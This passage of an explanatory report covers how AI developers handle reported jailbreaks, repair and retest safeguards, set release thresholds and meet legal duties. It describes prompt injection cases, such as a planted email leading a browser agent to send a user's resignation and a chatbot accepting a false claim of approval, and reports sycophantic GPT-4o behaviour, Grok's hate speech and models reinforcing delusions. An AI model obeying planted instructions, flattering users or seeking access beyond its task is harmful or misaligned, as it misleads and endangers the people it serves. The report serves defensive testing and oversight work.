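Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

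- limit nondisclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs, and let researchers tell governments and other affected companies
- publish the criteria for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm
- share jailbreaks and repairs with other developers regularly.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and publish how long the fixes took. Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks already meets some of these demands. It doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no nondisclosure agreement and lets them inform other companies. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process.

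Google objects that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right that fixes take a long time, that is a poor reason not to learn about the problem. A clearinghouse also has drawbacks. Its collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for theft, and under the proposal, the companies it grades would fund its rewards.

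The AI Security Institute and the NCSC are more cautious in *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). They welcome public programmes for reporting bypasses but warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advise companies to define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique identifier. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* says the agencies also want mature security management to come first, because a company without it might mishandle the reports. Barton-Cooper's email supports this, because SpaceXAI had a reporting address but no one answered.

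### Four kinds of repair

A developer can block one prompt, train the model against a class of attack, add a layer or remove a capability. For the refund chatbot that accepted a false claim of a manager's approval, the choices might be:

| Repair | What the shop does | What still gets through | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one prompt | Rejects messages with the wording Ana used | The same lie in other words | Very little |
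| Train against the class | Trains the model on many false claims of authority | Other kinds of lie, and unusual versions of this one | Some true claims meet suspicion |
| Add a layer | Makes the refund tool look for a recorded approval | Lies that don't involve approval | Refunds a manager approved but didn't record |
| Remove the capability | Takes the refund tool away | Lies that also fool the staff | Every customer waits for a person |

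Blocking a prompt is quick and allows time for a better repair. Training covers more attacks, but it is hard to predict how many more. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender that improved much less against jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style than on a standard benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training on a narrow set of attacks made an unfamiliar family of attacks more successful.

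A new layer of defense can work even if the model remains easy to fool. The shop's approval check reads a record that the customer can't change, so rewording the lie doesn't help the customer, although it might help an attacker get past Anthropic's new classifier.

Removing a capability is the most thorough fix when it can be separated from the rest of the system, as the refund tool can. Knowledge is harder to separate. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, since a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes this method as common for language models. But Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that other AI systems may help users restore abilities that a developer removed or withheld. In cybersecurity, removal would also take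 away the bug-fixing that Moussouris wants to protect.

### Checking that the repair works

Repeating the reported attack shows only that the developer has fixed that attack. A fuller check has four parts, shown here with invented results for two of the shop's repairs:

| Test | Before | After blocking the wording | After adding the approval check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's original message succeeds | 90% | 0% | 0% |
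| New wordings of the same lie succeed | 85% | 70% | 0% |
| Other kinds of lie succeed | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| The chatbot denies an honest request | 3% | 3% | 8% |

A shop that tested the two repairs only with Ana's message would think they were equally good. Testers who haven't seen the repair should write the new wordings, and the engineers shouldn't see those wordings until they have finished the repair. Otherwise they may fit the repair to the test. A tester who knows how the repair works should then try to get around it.

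The honest requests should include some from customers whose manager really approved a refund. The shop also needs a large enough sample of honest requests, since a rise from 6 to 10 denials in 200 requests could easily be chance. For Fable 5, the nearest legitimate requests are routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier blocked more of these requests but gave no figure.

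### Pass marks, safety cases and common standards

Some of these failures will remain when the release date comes. The simplest way for the company to decide whether to release the system is to set a pass mark in advance, such as the shop's limit of two wrongful refunds. This leaves little room for argument afterwards, but the result is only as reliable as the test.

Timm and colleagues propose an industry-wide pass mark, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires reasonable, state-of-the-art protection against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. It covers the same five areas as FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks. Several frontier models failed to meet it in summer 2026. A developer has a strong reason to delay releasing a model that fails, because the attacks use techniques that are easy to obtain. The standard works best as a minimum requirement, since passing it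 is only weak evidence that a model can resist new or adaptive attacks.

A pass mark can also become less strict over time. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Measuring capability gain has the same problem. Once several companies sell models that can do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model adds little, so each release makes the next look safer. A company can partly avoid this by also reporting the absolute severity of the harm.

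A company can instead base the release decision on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a model with dangerous cyber abilities, the argument might rest on four claims: the safeguards stop nearly all attempts, experts need many days to find a way around them, monitoring catches most people who succeed, and the company can close a new gap within hours. Listing the claims shows which findings matter. The argument might still hold if a jailbreak takes an expert a month to find, but not if a beginner can find one in ten minutes.

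The argument can also look stronger than it is. If the four claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The company that wants to release the product also usually writes the case. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 assessment, judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their biological safeguards but not a complete safety case. It found almost no information from Google DeepMind and criticised xAI for mentioning "filters" without explaining them.

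Common standards would make such claims easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to developers, in four groups:

- **Comparability (1 and 2).** Report results on shared benchmarks, including over-refusal and results for each kind of biological risk. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
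- **Deployment (3).** Assess each major version of the service separately, because the same model may come with different safeguards.
- **Change over time (4 and 5).** State how safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how new findings lead to a fresh assessment.
- **Scientific use (6 and 7).** Give vetted researchers special access, with extra oversight if the model's restrictions are looser for them.

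The third recommendation would have required separate assessments of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly miss access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these and indicate which attackers a product can withstand. The seven recommendations set out what companies should report, but somebody still has to decide what result is good enough.

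### Legal and voluntary duties

The strongest legal duty to run adversarial tests is in Europe. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. American law puts more weight on disclosure:

| Rule | Duty | Consequence of ignoring it |
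|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Test the model adversarially, document the tests and reduce the risks | Since August 2026, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Follow more detailed rules, including outside evaluation in most cases | Voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way |
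| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, since January 2026 | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risk, summarise the results and any use of outside evaluators, and report critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Fines |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | None |

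The two state laws apply to large developers of the most powerful models. California's law doesn't require any particular adversarial test, and a jailbreak that has caused no harm would probably not count as a critical incident under it.

Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By the end of December, each must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding and, according to Faisal, carries no penalty for missing a deadline.

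### Who tests and who can stop a release

An auditor who reads only the company's summaries can check whether the company followed its own procedures. To judge whether the safeguards work, the auditor would need to attack the full product, see which layer blocked each attempt, and test versions with the safeguards off. The auditor's independence also matters, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Publishing the findings, or sending them directly to the board and a regulator, would make an unwelcome result harder to hide.

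Government testers don't work for the companies whose models they test, but they depend on those companies for access. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting these models, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Keeping the framework secret may stop companies from training their models to pass, but outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

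Few testers can stop a release. None of the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led to a cancelled release, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear who inside the companies had the final decision or a veto. Of the 12 companies in that review, only Anthropic documented in detail a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company could make a simple fix by naming one person who can block a release and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date, and by requiring the board to record its reasons if it overrules that person.

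Governments have more power but less practice in using it. The European Commission can request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses. In the United States, the June case showed that Commerce was willing to use export controls for the same purpose. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. CNAS recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry, grade it and match the response to the grade. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks for users to closing public access. Under this process, officials in June would have had to test whether weaker models could do the same work before deciding whether to take Fable 5 offline.

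## Testing again after each update

Companies decide whether to release a product based on tests of one version, but they keep changing the product after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. A regression test repeats earlier tests after an update to check whether something that worked has broken. Repeating every test is expensive, so testers need to know which results each kind of change makes out of date.

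| What changes | Results that expire | Results that usually carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Almost every rate, including over-refusal, and the accuracy of any probe of the model's internal activity | Tests of protections outside the model, such as the shop's check for a recorded approval |
| System prompt | Refusal, jailbreak and prompt injection rates for that product | Results for the bare model and for products with other prompts |
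| Classifiers | Attack success and over-refusal rates for the whole system | Results with the classifiers off |
| Tools and permissions | Tests of the agent's actions and of prompt injection | Results with no tools attached |
| Reasoning effort | Rates for anyone who uses the new default | Rates for customers who still choose the old setting |
| Routing between models | Rates for the product as a whole | Rates for each model tested directly |
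| A customer's own fine-tuning | Rates for that customer's copy | Results for the original model |

Changing how a product routes requests between models can change its failure rate, even if the models stay the same. Suppose one model fails on 1% of risky requests and another on 5%. If the first model's share of these requests falls from 80% to 50%, the overall failure rate rises from 1.8% to 3%. Outsiders may be unable to measure this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) points out that ChatGPT moves some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, but that researchers have no way to test this automatically at scale.

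The system prompt can matter as much as the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt included a refusal policy, and that adding a warning about jailbreaks to the prompt greatly reduced the attack success rate. Neither result would apply to a product without those instructions.

The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on how much reasoning a model does. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The tests covered behavior outside medicine, such as whether the model would seek more access or resources than its task needed. With reasoning on, the rate of good behavior was 1.2 percentage points lower in a copy trained on 75% harmful answers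 than in one trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. A company that tested only the default setting would have missed the damage, and customers who turned reasoning off to save money would have got the worse model. The study used one small model, so the effect in commercial models could be larger or smaller.

### How much behaviour has shifted

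*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The June version directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21% in March. With a popular jailbreak, it answered 31% of them, down from 78%. But most of the attention went to a test of identifying prime numbers, on which GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse.

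AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* found that the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper used only prime numbers to test whether GPT-4 could tell primes from composites. The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent collapse in accuracy was mostly due to this change in guesses. The paper also counted code as a failure if the model put formatting marks around it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version.

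The revised paper added composite numbers and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. However, it used random composites, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics had excluded any number with a factor below 30, so the March model may have been better only at easy cases. Their criticism doesn't affect the refusal and jailbreak results. Red teams mostly test how a model behaves. The critics say developers often change this through further training, while what the model can do stays fairly stable between updates.

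OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but together they made the model sycophantic. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The model did well on the company's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

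A change of instructions caused an uglier failure that July, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to a new line in the system prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's later explanation, which blamed an update that had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok repeated hate speech in threads that already contained it. The update was live for 16 hours. Testing the model without its system prompt would have missed the problem. Testing the product with single questions might have missed it too, because the failure depended partly on earlier posts in a thread.

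Some models change without an announcement. Kirgis and colleagues had a model play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and recorded ChatGPT-5's replies in October 2025. They compared these with replies from an August test that used the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed good ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the interface and model name were the same. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

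Later versions aren't always better. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured delusion-linked behaviour at 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

In spring 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse without altering the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. These changes reduced the product's quality rather than its safety, but similar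 ones could weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing at first.

An unannounced change can also be an improvement. On 1 September, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) publicised a test by LatchBio, a biology software company, of how well models refuse disguised requests for dangerous work while still answering routine ones. The current version of Grok 4.6 did much better than earlier versions that LatchBio had tested under the same name. A result for "Grok 4.6" is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the test.

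### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

An update can make a model safer in one area and no safer in others, so retesting only the improved area can make the update look like a clear success. Timm and colleagues found that ten of their expert's attack variants were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks or more. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for the newer model.

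The fall in biology is unlikely to be luck. If the ten variants were independent and the two models equally weak, all ten differences would point the same way only about once in 500 times. The variants share building blocks, so the evidence is weaker than that. Counting universal jailbreaks exaggerates small changes near the 75% threshold, because a variant that fell from 76% to 74% would drop out of the count but remain almost as useful to an attacker.

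The tests took place two weeks apart, and Grok 4.5's replies could be up to 30,000 tokens long instead of 8,192. The higher limit probably made little difference, since the lower one may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to find out whether an update has raised the failure rate from 2% to 4%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new rates, the number of independent prompts it needs for each version is about

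$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

This calculation holds only if the prompts are independent. Twenty rewordings of one request give much less information than twenty different requests, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others.

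A team needs fewer prompts if it sends the same ones to both versions, because this removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder to refuse than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 15 produce a failure in both versions, 5 only in the old one and 25 only in the new one. The failure rates are still 2% and 4%, but the versions differ on only 30 prompts. The team then needs just under 600 prompts, each sent to both versions, about half as many as before.

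Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in each answer. Kaplan ran every model twice on the same questions and found that the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the 180 self-interest prompts. Most of the noise came from the models and only 2% to 16% from the judge, so adding questions would have improved precision more than finding a better judge. The 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, far larger than a rise from 2% to 4%. A team that finds no change should therefore report how large a change it could have missed.

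An overall rate can hide opposite changes in different areas, as the Grok comparison shows, so teams also need to compare versions by category. But if nothing has changed and a team checks 20 categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The team could keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% by using a stricter threshold of 0.25% for each category. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in one category would then take about 2,170 unpaired prompts per version. Retesting only the suspicious categories with new prompts would take fewer prompts. A false alarm would have to happen twice, so the chance that any category fails both tests is about 5%. A real rise would also have to show up twice, which would happen only 64% of the time if both tests had 80% power. The second test should therefore be larger.

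### Keeping the old tests while adding new ones

A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful over time. Developers block prompts that have circulated widely, and may train their models on others, deliberately or not. A model can also score near the maximum, which leaves little room to measure further progress. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's latest model at the time scored above 97% on several prompt injection benchmarks. But if a team replaces all its prompts at once, it can't tell whether a higher failure rate comes from a weaker product or a harder test.

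The team can avoid both problems by running the old and new versions on the old and new prompts. These results are invented:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 6% | 15% |
| New version fails | 1% | 14% |

The new prompts show little change, so the developer may have fixed the known attacks without making the model much more resistant to others. The old prompts alone would suggest a large improvement, while comparing 6% with 14% would suggest that the product had become much worse.

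The new prompts also need to test both versions fairly. If testers develop them by attacking only the new version, they will keep the attacks that work on it, and the old version will look safer than it was. They should write the prompts without trying them on either version, or search for attacks on both with equal effort.

After each update, the team can add some of the new prompts to the fixed set and retire old ones that every version now passes, except a few that check whether past failures have returned. It should keep part of the set private. Timm and colleagues also recommend turning successful jailbreaks into reusable templates. A template can produce new wording for each test, so a system can't pass just by blocking the old wording.

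### A procedure for each update

The shop could retest its refund chatbot in five steps:

1. Record the exact configuration: the model snapshot, system prompt, classifier settings, tools, permissions, reasoning effort, routing rules and judge. Keep the old version available if possible, and save its full replies in case the provider withdraws it.
2. Run the fixed tests on both versions side by side, and run the old version twice to measure the noise. Test the same product that customers use. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the programming interface as in the chat application.
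3. Search for new attacks, especially on whatever changed. Give some testers an open brief.
4. Release the update in stages. If the chatbot had a million conversations a day and sent 1% of them to the new version, a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 would occur about ten times a day instead of 1,000.
5. Watch live use, including complaints, and decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old version.

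The fourth step limits the damage only if the fifth works. GPT-4o's trial with a small group of users didn't reveal the problem, because OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the model. Returning to the old version also takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, although it had reduced much of the harm the night before by changing the system prompt.

Anthropic made similar changes after the problems with Claude Code. It promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to release riskier changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same build as customers.

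### Continuous red teaming

Some companies now search for attacks continuously, not just before a launch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for a browser agent. An attacker model tests prompt injections in a simulator and refines them based on the agent's reasoning and actions. In one successful attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on the new kinds of attack and gave the updated model to all Atlas users. Because this training changes the model's weights, each repair also needs a regression test.

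By July 2026, OpenAI had used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. An early version found attacks using forged reasoning that could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but they worked less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-Red*, only 0.05% of the finished attacker's direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do much better.

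Outside testers can take part in a similar cycle before release. OpenAI describes working in rounds with the UK AI Security Institute, which attacked a prototype, then attacked again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Automated testing can probably keep up with releases. AutoRISE's searches were quick and cheap enough for a large company to run something similar after every substantial update. Automated attackers can also succeed more often than people. In a replica of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But an automated attacker searches for the failures its designers reward. A program rewarded for successful prompt injections would not have discovered that GPT-4o was flattering its users.

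Human testing is harder to speed up, and judging by the times Davies reported, it takes longer as safeguards improve. A company could save its human testers for major updates, but the instructions that caused trouble for Grok and Claude Code would probably have counted as minor updates. It could also release updates less often. If a full human retest takes three weeks and the company changes the model's weights every two weeks, customers will always be using a version that nobody has fully tested.
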